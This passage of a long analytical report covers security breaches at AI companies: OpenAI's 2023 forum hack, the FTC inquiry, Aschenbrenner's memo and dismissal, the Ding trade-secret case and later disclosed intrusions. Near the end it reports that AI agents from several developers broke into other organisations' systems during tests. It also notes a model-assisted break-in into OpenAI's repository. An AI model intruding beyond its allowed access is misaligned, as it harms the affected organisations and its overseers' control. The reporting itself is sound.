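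In November 2025 the court refused to rehear the case. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, according to the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), and the justices denied the petition on 29 June (*Order List*, 2026). The conviction therefore stands, and it remains uncertain whether a person with no duty to speak can commit obstruction by saying nothing.

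The Uber case also bears on OpenAI's belief that a private individual was nothing to worry about. Uber's two hackers were private individuals too, and the company knew their real names. Uber paid them to keep quiet about its own data, but that did nothing to protect their next victim, the online training company Lynda.com. According to federal prosecutors, the two men broke into Lynda.com after the cover-up and tried to extort money from it as well.

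### What the FTC asked OpenAI in July 2023

OpenAI was not under any known federal investigation in April 2023. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, had asked the FTC on 30 March to open one, but that complaint did not itself start a proceeding. The agency was investigating by July, and the comparison with Uber is less remote from then on.

On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post published a leaked copy of a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. It contained 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents, according to *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The agency wanted to know whether OpenAI's handling of privacy and data security, or harm it had caused to people's reputations, broke Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

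The FTC asked OpenAI how many users the March bug had affected, what information it had exposed and how the company had responded. It also asked about other security incidents, though summaries of the document differ on how broad those questions were. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023) quotes a question about any "incident, outage, bug, or other data security vulnerability" and adds that it concerned incidents that may have affected the company's language models. Logan (2023), in *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, describes questions about the company's awareness of other vulnerabilities and of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses deceptive text to make a model ignore its instructions. The broadest description is in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare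 Preliminary View*, which says the agency asked about "any other security incidents". That article wrongly dates the March bug to 2020, so it may be less reliable on the wording.

Whether OpenAI had to mention the forum breach depends on which description of the question is most accurate. If the question covered any security incident, it plainly included the breach. If it covered only incidents affecting the language models, OpenAI could argue that the hacker had read about the models but had not accessed them. Companies also routinely negotiate with the agency's staff over how much such a demand covers, so OpenAI may have answered a different version from the one that leaked.

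Nobody outside the company and the agency knows what OpenAI wrote to the FTC. FTC investigations are normally confidential, and many end without any action. The FTC may have learned about the breach in 2023, a year before the public did, or it may never have asked a question that covered it. If OpenAI was asked such a question and deliberately left the breach out of its answer, that would look much more like what happened at Uber. There is no evidence that it did, but OpenAI's answer could matter more legally than anything its executives are known to have done in April.

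Altman said publicly that he was disappointed the investigation had begun with a leak, which would "not help build trust". Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying the company was "confident we follow the law" and protected users' privacy. Nothing in the reporting on the forum breach contradicts that, since the breach concerned the company's own secrets.

### What OpenAI promised the White House

On 21 July 2023, eight days after the leak, OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces them all, and none commits the companies to reporting a breach.

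The closest is a promise to work towards sharing information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards". In context, that last phrase more naturally means tricking a model into doing something its developer has forbidden, though it could be stretched to include hacking past a company's defences. The companies committed only to joining or setting up a forum for such exchanges, with no duty to report any particular event.

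The companies promised to guard unreleased model weights, limit access to employees who need it and watch for insider threats. They made no comparable promise about algorithmic secrets, which the hacker had reportedly taken from OpenAI a few months earlier. The commitments mentioned trade secrets only as a benchmark for weights, which were to get the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released, so even the promise about weights did not cover the models OpenAI was then selling.

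The companies did agree to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI had already opened a bug bounty programme in April 2023, the same month as the all-hands meeting. But the commitments did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone when an outsider had exploited a weakness.

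## What did employees fear about Chinese espionage, and what happened to the one who warned the board?

OpenAI's executives were reassured by their belief that the hacker was a private individual, but the breach worried some employees. If one person working alone could read researchers' messages about the company's newest technology, a foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same and go further. According to the Times article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, these employees feared that countries such as China could steal technology that was still mostly a tool for work and research but might later endanger American national security. The breach also made people inside the company ask how seriously it took security.

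This is hard to fault as reasoning about ability. An intelligence service can do whatever a lone hacker can, and it can also recruit employees, buy knowledge of software flaws that nobody else has found, and wait for years. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. A skilled individual with several weeks and up to $10,000 belongs in the second class. The fifth covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND assumed would have about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

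The forum breach shows much less about how far such a service would get, since the hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems that hold the models and nobody has reported whether he tried. It also doesn't show how much China stood to gain. The Times reported that by July 2024 Chinese companies were building systems nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the paper it was "not crazy to think that China will soon be ahead". That progress reduces what a Chinese laboratory would learn from any one theft, but it also means the laboratory has the engineers and computers to use what it learns.

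### The memo, the warning and the dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner raised the worry about Chinese espionage with OpenAI's board in a memo. He had joined the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Most of what the public knows about the memo comes from his account in the June 2024 interview with Patel.

He said that in 2023 he wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, and most told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the directors had started pressing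 them about security.

Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said the person who delivered the warning told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive. He conceded that he probably hadn't been at his most diplomatic.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and on how secure the most advanced AI should be. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman that month, and most employees, but not Aschenbrenner, had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign.

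OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking. The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said that people at OpenAI did this all the time and that he had removed a sensitive reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the rest, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of the work people do) by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI also complained that he had not been forthcoming about who had received the document, and that he had discussed policy with outsiders in ways it disliked.

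Aschenbrenner says the company told him that it fired him for these offences, rather than warning him again, because he had already been warned over the memo. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns, but that "this did not lead to his separation".

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner didn't claim that the memo was the only reason he was fired. OpenAI could have opened its investigation because of the alleged leak and then punished him more harshly because he already had a warning on file. In that case, a spokesperson might say that his concerns hadn't led to his departure, since the company objected to how he had raised them. That would be rather misleading, because he would have kept his job if he hadn't gone to the board.

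There is some reason to be cautious about Aschenbrenner's version. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi that strongly favours him, notes that it is only one side of the story. For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) interviewed former colleagues who remembered him as abrasive. Two people told her they had overheard him reveal at a holiday party how many AI chips OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and the man he was supposedly talking to both denied this through spokespeople, and OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was unrelated.

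On the other hand, OpenAI has had several chances to contradict him. It did not respond when Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his account that June. In its statement a month later, as quoted by the Times, OpenAI disputed the reason for his dismissal but not the warning or the remark about racism. He also turned down equity worth close to a million dollars rather than sign an exit agreement that would have limited his freedom to tell his story, though that doesn't prove the story is true.

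The memo and the warning are therefore very likely real. The warning probably counted against him, since employers normally consider earlier warnings when they decide whether to dismiss someone, but outsiders can't tell how much without seeing the personnel file. The law may have offered him little help, because whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and poor security is seldom illegal.

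### Was there a second incident?

The Times took the "major security incident" in Aschenbrenner's interview to be the forum breach. The dates make this doubtful.

He said that he wrote the memo, that an incident happened a few weeks later, and that he then sent the memo to the board. This is consistent with the Times, which wrote that he sent the memo to the board after the breach but did not say when he wrote it. His account conflicts with that of OpenAI, which said that it had dealt with the breach and told its board before he joined. If that is right, he could not have written an internal memo weeks before the breach.

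OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, and Patel described Aschenbrenner as one of its first members. He may have started work a little earlier. He told Patel that he was "right before my cliff" when he left, referring to the date when a new employee first earns equity, usually after a year at American technology companies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, so he probably joined in the spring or early summer of 2023. By then, the executives had already told the staff about the forum breach or were about to.

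| Possible explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had another serious incident after he joined | Fits his order of events and OpenAI's statement | The Times believed he meant the forum breach |
| He meant the forum breach but heard about it late | A new employee could have missed the April meeting | He said the incident "occurred" after he wrote the memo |
| He meant the forum breach and already worked at OpenAI | Fits his order of events | Contradicts OpenAI, and he would have passed his cliff by April 2024 |

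Patel's transcript has a footnote at this point in the interview stating that an item previously linked on the page "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote identifies neither the linked event nor the one Aschenbrenner meant. If the link had led to coverage of the forum breach, the correction would almost rule out that breach as the incident he meant. But Patel published the interview a month before the Times report, so the link may have pointed to something already public, such as the ChatGPT bug of March 2023.

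The most likely explanation (perhaps 70%) is that there were two separate incidents. The reporter would only have had to connect a vague remark on a podcast with a breach that sources had described to him. This would also explain why OpenAI's statement oddly objected to how Aschenbrenner had characterised the incident, when in the interview he had called it "major" and said that it worried him but hadn't described it.

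If this is right, OpenAI had a second serious incident in 2023 or early 2024 that the public knows almost nothing about, and the first public hint of the forum breach came from the Times. OpenAI's statement would then be accurate about the forum breach but would not mention the other incident. Neither Aschenbrenner nor OpenAI has publicly clarified this.

### Could a spy have taken the models?

William Saunders, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's, later gave stronger evidence for employees' fear of espionage than the forum breach did. In September 2024, he told a Senate subcommittee that during his three years on OpenAI's technical staff, the company had long periods when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

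GPT-4 existed inside the company from the summer of 2022, and Saunders left in early 2024, so some of these vulnerabilities were open within about a year of the forum breach. If hundreds of engineers could bypass the controls on the systems that house the models, a spy needed to recruit only one of them, or perhaps just take over one of their accounts.

Saunders did not say that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities, and he gave no dates or technical details. He described a danger from insiders, and outsiders might have found the vulnerabilities much harder to exploit. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions, and he was asking Congress to regulate the industry, so he had a reason to dwell on its failings. Still, as an engineer, he was well placed to know whether he could have bypassed the controls himself.

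RAND's 2024 report suggests that OpenAI's employees could have been right even if the company wasn't unusually careless. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and described five levels of security to match five classes of attacker. Protection against the most capable states would probably take years to build and need help from national security agencies. The report is now partly out of date because RAND chose its attackers' budgets before AI agents could break into companies by themselves, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Some attacks are probably much cheaper today.

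A company's weak defences show what a spy could take, but the best public evidence of whether spies have taken anything comes from a criminal case at another company.

### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By spring 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to government figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The secrets concerned the hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models.

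Prosecutors treated this as more than an ordinary theft because of Ding's career plans. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes trial evidence that he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

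In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* stated that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but let the theft convictions stand.

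To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government. They failed because at trial they had based the theft on his uploads, which ended in April 2023, while their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors also offered no evidence that he forwarded the secrets to anybody, according to The Wire China.

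On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). He is appealing, but on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a Beijing start-up investor called MiraclePlus, and on three related entities, under a 2023 law against significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government can impose such sanctions without proving its case to a jury.

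The case supports part of what OpenAI's employees feared, though it doesn't show that the Chinese state stole anything. One engineer took secrets from one of the world's richest technology companies for about a year, using little more than a notes application, and planned to use them in China. The theft succeeded even though Chhabria, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

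The court found that Ding stole Google's secrets but had no proven ties to a foreign government. OpenAI's executives described their hacker in nearly the same way. Yet the court also found that Ding planned to profit from the secrets in China. Because Google worked with law enforcement, investigators gathered evidence about his contacts, and a judge considered publicly whether that evidence linked him to a government.

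### What officials now accuse China of

The most prominent recent accusation concerns distillation, which doesn't require a breach. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That intelligence could also help the companies detect breaches, because a company that knows how a foreign service operates is more likely to recognise the service's activity in its own logs.

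There is also evidence of attempts to break in, including phishing emails that a suspected Chinese group sent to OpenAI employees. There is no publicly proven case of the Chinese state taking model weights or algorithmic secrets from a frontier developer. Chinese intelligence has very likely tried, given its resources and the value of the technology, but it is much harder to say whether it has succeeded.

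Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, so she was presumably among the directors the executives told about the forum breach. In CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, she argued that the government has a critical national security interest in protecting the trade secrets of leading American AI companies. She said understanding what those companies are building is equally critical, and that the government can do both at once.

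### Suspicion by nationality

OpenAI could not lawfully respond to fears of Chinese espionage by refusing to employ Chinese people. The Times noted that federal and California law prohibit the company from turning people away because of their nationality. There are exceptions for work that legally requires citizenship, such as some classified projects, but most research at an AI company doesn't qualify.

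Policy researchers also told the Times that keeping foreigners out of American projects could seriously slow American progress. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Matt Knight, OpenAI's security chief, gave the paper a similar answer. "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," he said, adding that this came with risks that the company needed to figure out. In the Star-Advertiser's reprint, he doesn't explain how OpenAI meant to do so.

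Nationality is a very poor guide to who will steal, though people who favour extra scrutiny of Chinese employees have a serious argument. They usually say that even an honest researcher could become a risk against his will, because a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can put pressure on relatives who still live in China. But if, for illustration, one Chinese researcher in a thousand were passing on secrets, a ban would shut out 999 innocent people to stop that one, and Chinese intelligence could still recruit an American who needed money.

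Suspicion can also affect how the law treats people. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, but he let the espionage charges go to trial. In June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reported.

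All this helps explain the alleged remark by OpenAI's human resources department, though it doesn't make the remark easier to defend. Employees of Chinese origin had good reason to worry that talk of Chinese spies might bring suspicion on them. But the memo, as Aschenbrenner describes it, criticised the company's defences against foreign actors, and a company can guard against a government's spies without suspecting everyone born in that country. Since nobody has published the memo, outsiders can't check whether he also proposed treating Chinese colleagues differently.

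Controls that apply to everyone avoid much of this problem. Ding could copy thousands of pages because Google's systems let an engineer paste confidential text into his notes and upload them. Blocking such uploads, or triggering an alarm after the first few dozen, would have worked regardless of his nationality. Hundreds of people could have exploited the vulnerabilities that Saunders described, and OpenAI could have fixed them without considering where anyone came from.

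### How OpenAI tightened its security

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing several people close to OpenAI, that the company had imposed stricter controls on sensitive information and was vetting staff more thoroughly. The work had begun in 2024, according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

OpenAI's most relevant change was a policy called "information tenting". McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says the policy drastically limits which employees may see sensitive algorithms or discuss certain projects in shared spaces. The company also installed fingerprint scanners to control access to its offices and kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection. Under information tenting, an intruder who gets into one employee's account should find only that person's projects, whereas a forum open to many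 researchers exposes everyone's.

Under these limits, researchers can't talk about their work over lunch, so they will sometimes repeat each other's mistakes, and fewer people will know enough to notice when a project is unsafe. OpenAI's early culture of open discussion avoided these problems. Stricter vetting also brings back the problem of nationality, depending on what the vetters look for. Design & Reuse mentioned concerns that the focus on Chinese espionage was encouraging xenophobia in the industry.

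According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI sped up the changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model in January 2025 that it had allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. Fingerprint scanners can't prevent this kind of training, called distillation, so either the episode made OpenAI more worried about Chinese rivals in general, or it had other reasons that it didn't share. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any particular incident and was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", a statement also quoted in City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

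The overhaul seems to partly vindicate Aschenbrenner. He had warned that OpenAI was protecting its weights and algorithmic secrets too weakly, and within about two years the company was spending heavily to protect both. But OpenAI had also become far more valuable and had more to lose, so the spending doesn't prove that its security in 2023 was as bad as he thought.

A 2026 case shows that the new measures have not removed the danger from insiders. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who joined in July 2025, with planting it, though he is presumed innocent unless convicted (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). Monitoring only Chinese employees would not have covered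 him.

OpenAI handled the recorder differently from the forum breach. According to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, the company reported the discovery to the FBI and dismissed the engineer. Agents arrested him on 9 October, nine days after staff found the device, and the public learned the details from the criminal complaint within the following week.

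## How have AI companies reported later intrusions into their own systems?

The public learned about the recording device within about two weeks of its discovery, and most other known intrusions since 2024 have also become public much faster than the forum breach did. But AI companies have mostly volunteered news of attacks that failed or that exposed customers' data. When outsiders reached something the company wanted to keep to itself, someone else usually reported the intrusion.

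### A phishing campaign that failed

On 9 October 2024, three months after the Times article, OpenAI published a report about misuse of its models that also described an attack on the company itself. A group called SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspected was based in China, had emailed employees at their work and personal addresses while posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. The attachment contained malware that could take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI heard about the campaign from a source it considered credible, and its security team contacted the employees who seemed to be targets. The company said its existing defences had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes.

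In May 2024, the security firm Proofpoint had described what was almost certainly the same campaign. It counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom seemed connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it didn't name. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the target about five months later.

This disclosure was useful because other AI companies could search their own mail for similar messages. It was also easy to make, because blocking an attack makes a company look vigilant and OpenAI could add that it had closed the ChatGPT accounts the group was using.

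### Breaches that exposed customers' data

OpenAI used a supplier called Mixpanel to analyse visits to the website for its API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an intruder had copied some of its data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November gave OpenAI the affected dataset. OpenAI published an account of the breach the next day and began emailing affected customers. The intruder had taken names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect phishing emails.

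Google took longer to report a similar breach. In June 2025 intruders copied contact details and sales notes about small and medium-sized businesses from a database Google kept with the software company Salesforce. Google disclosed this on 5 August by adding a paragraph to a blog post in which its researchers had warned other companies about the same kind of attack. It finished emailing the affected businesses three days later.

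Both companies behaved reasonably well, but neither case is much evidence of how they would handle a theft of their own secrets. European data protection law covers names and email addresses, so the companies probably had to notify at least some people. Once a company has emailed thousands of customers, the news is effectively public. OpenAI could also point out that the intruder had broken into a supplier's systems rather than its own.

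### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Bloomberg, rather than Anthropic, disclosed the best-known case at the company. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement, through a supplier's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the group before Bloomberg contacted the company. The group could use the model but didn't have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

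Meta's case also involved a supplier. Wired reported in April 2026 that Meta had paused its work with Mercor after a breach there. Mercor hires experts to produce training data for several frontier developers. Such custom data can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its models, so the breach could have exposed information close to algorithmic secrets. Mercor confirmed the breach, but the public learned of Meta's pause from anonymous sources.

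The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had left an access key in public code. The key gave access to dozens of the company's models, including unreleased ones. About two months earlier, the security firm GitGuardian had warned the employee, but the key still worked at the end of April. Nobody has shown that an intruder used it, so this may have been only an exposure rather than an intrusion.

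xAI did announce an alleged theft of its secrets in August 2025, when it sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The Google and OpenAI insider cases also came out through the courts. A company or a prosecutor can take a known employee to court, and the filings are usually public. An unidentified hacker gives the company nobody to sue, so this route to disclosure is much less likely after a break-in from outside.

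### The TanStack attack on OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure of an intrusion in May 2026 is the best evidence that it has become more open. Attackers had hidden malware in TanStack, a collection of free software components that many programmers use, and it infected two OpenAI employees' devices. The cybersecurity news site The Hacker News reported on 15 May that OpenAI had found unauthorised access to some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could open. The intruders extracted "limited credential material", meaning things like passwords and keys. OpenAI said they took no other code or information and no user data.

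OpenAI reportedly kept its 2023 breach private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The same reasoning would have allowed silence here, but the company disclosed the incident within days or at most a couple of weeks.

OpenAI had other reasons to disclose the intrusion. The TanStack attack was already public and had not targeted OpenAI in particular, so being one of its victims was not very embarrassing. The attack also forced updates to OpenAI's Mac software, and the company had to give users some explanation. Still, OpenAI could have asked people to update without mentioning its code repositories, and it deserves some credit for mentioning them.

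### The researchers who reached OpenAI's code

The later intrusion most like the 2023 breach happened in July 2026, four days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, got into OpenAI employees' accounts and from there into an internal code repository. They started from OpenAI's public help forum, where customers discuss its products, whereas the 2023 hacker had read a private staff forum.

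The fullest account is *Hacking OpenAI*, by the researchers rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), who had spent a few months looking for weaknesses at frontier AI companies. People could log in to OpenAI's help forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the team suspected that breaking into it might give them access to other OpenAI services. They began on 23 July, using Anthropic's model Claude. An older version couldn't complete the attack, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next evening, and the new model got them into the forum by the following morning. The researchers chose the targets and the strategy. KIberblick's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026), a German article that checked their report, quotes their remark that "skilled human guidance remained important".

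Almost everything else happened on Saturday 25 July. The team took control of the forum early in the morning (UTC) and reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty programme a few hours later. In the afternoon they used a separate weakness in OpenAI's login system to enter several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, the company's coding agent. One account was connected to the internal repository, and the team used it to propose a harmless change there to prove that they had got in. They added this to their report, messaged friends at OpenAI to make sure somebody saw it, and stopped at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix that night, roughly 14 hours after the first report.

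According to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026), people who know OpenAI's systems told the Wall Street Journal that the repository holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". (Her article dates the events to June, a month too early.) The repository probably doesn't contain model weights, according to 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. The researchers say that they avoided reading anything sensitive. OpenAI reviewed its records and found limited reading of code changes and metadata, which is information about the files rather than their contents.

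A thief with the same access could have taken much more. The 2023 hacker reportedly read what employees wrote about their technology, but this intrusion gave access to the code itself. It might also have given access to Slack and email, since people can connect those services to ChatGPT and Codex.

International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected login tokens, the codes that keep a person signed in. Only some of the tokens the researchers found belonged to employees, so others presumably belonged to ordinary users. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, anyone who logged in to the forum before the fix could have lost control of their ChatGPT account. Nobody has reported that OpenAI told those users.

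Discourse, which makes and hosts the forum software, published a security notice on 28 July, three days after the break-in, so other organisations using it could protect themselves. The public didn't hear that anyone had reached OpenAI's code until the researchers' blog post, dated 13 September, 50 days after the break-in. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) credits the post with disclosing the breach. Wide coverage followed the Journal's article of 17 September. Two days later, The Hacker News noted that OpenAI had still not publicly described the weakness in its login system.

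### Did OpenAI keep the Hacktron case quiet?

In OpenAI's defence, companies routinely let researchers announce what they find through a bounty programme, and the people who got in had no wish to misuse the access. OpenAI may also have been able to stop them from publishing. When the programme opened in 2023, its rules required researchers to keep details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release (Fortune, 2023). If that rule still applied in 2026, OpenAI probably agreed to the blog post. The post includes a comment from the company and leaves out a link at its request, which suggests that the two sides had discussed it.

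But permission to publish is weaker than disclosure, because the public might never have heard about the case if the researchers had taken the money and not published. News outlets also quoted no statement on whether OpenAI checked if anyone else had used the same route earlier, which is what a worried customer would most want to know.

OpenAI paid the researchers a modest $6,500 on 1 September, although it had raised its top reward to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). OpenAI said the payment "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", because its programme explicitly excluded tests on the forum. The exclusion makes sense, since a company can't invite strangers to attack its suppliers. But it also means that the researchers' first step was unauthorised, and that more cautious researchers would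 have stopped before they found the way into OpenAI's code. A foreign intelligence service would have ignored the rule and could have paid far more than $6,500 for the result.

In the week of the Wall Street Journal's article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had carried out a serious security audit, found some serious problems and fixed them. In the remarks that 凤凰网 reported, he didn't say what the problems were or whether anyone had exploited them.

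### When companies speak up

The table compares the main cases with the 2023 breach.

| Intrusion | When it happened | When the public learned | Who told the public | What the outsiders reached | Who heard privately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | 4 July 2024 | The New York Times | Staff discussions of model design | Staff and board |
| Phishing of OpenAI staff | By May 2024 | 9 October 2024 | OpenAI | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Targeted employees |
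| Google's sales database | June 2025 | 5 August 2025 | Google | Business contact details | Affected businesses |
| Mixpanel | By 9 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | OpenAI | Names and email addresses of API customers | Affected customers |
| Anthropic's Mythos | From 7 April 2026 | 21 April 2026 | Bloomberg | Use of a restricted model | Not reported |
| TanStack malware at OpenAI | May 2026 | By 15 May 2026 | OpenAI | Credentials in internal code repositories | Not reported |
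| Hacktron's research | 25 July 2026 | 13 September 2026 | Hacktron | Staff accounts and an internal code repository | OpenAI and Discourse |

The companies themselves announced the failed attack and both losses of customer data. In the other four cases, outsiders reached something the company wanted to protect for its own sake, and the company was the first to report the intrusion in only one, the TanStack attack.

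The prospect that somebody else will publish probably also pushes companies to disclose. Anthropic commented on Mythos once Bloomberg had the story, and OpenAI named its models as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had gone public (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). But either company might eventually have spoken without that pressure, so it is hard to tell whether the pressure prompted them or they were simply slow.

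In 2023 an unknown outsider reportedly got into OpenAI's systems and copied its algorithmic secrets. None of these developers has voluntarily disclosed a breach like that. If it happened again and the hacker stayed quiet, OpenAI would probably (perhaps 65%) not tell the public unless a law required it. Judging by how it handled the recording device, it would be more likely to call the FBI than it was in 2023. These guesses rest on seven cases, five of them at OpenAI or its supplier, and a single candid disclosure of stolen secrets would change them a lot.

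### Breaches that nobody has counted

The shorter delays since 2024 are also weaker evidence of progress than they seem, because a delay can be measured only once the breach becomes public. A table drawn up in June 2024 would have omitted the forum breach, which was not yet public. If another company has kept a 2025 breach secret, that breach is also missing from this table, and the breaches with the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Torr, a researcher interviewed by Scientific American (2026) about the Hugging Face incident, thought that some companies may have been less forthcoming than OpenAI and Hugging Face.

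Companies also can't disclose intrusions they haven't noticed. Hacktron later tested the same kind of weakness at many other organisations, uploading thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the software that processed them. KIberblick reports that, to the team's knowledge, only the online shopping company Shopify noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to warn about break-ins by its own models hadn't noticed them either, according to Fortune (2026). So there have certainly been more intrusions into AI companies than the public has heard about, and there is no good way to estimate how many more.

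## What did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about voluntary disclosure?

OpenAI did not notice when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack and told the public about it before OpenAI found out that its models were responsible. Over the next two months, the public learned that models made by Anthropic, Meta and Google had also got into other organisations' systems during tests.

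These cases are a fairer test of voluntary disclosure than most earlier intrusions, because several companies faced much the same choice within a few weeks of each other. Anthropic and Meta acknowledged their incidents within about two weeks of learning of them. Google said nothing publicly about its incident for about seven weeks, until a newspaper asked about it.

### When OpenAI knew, and whom it told

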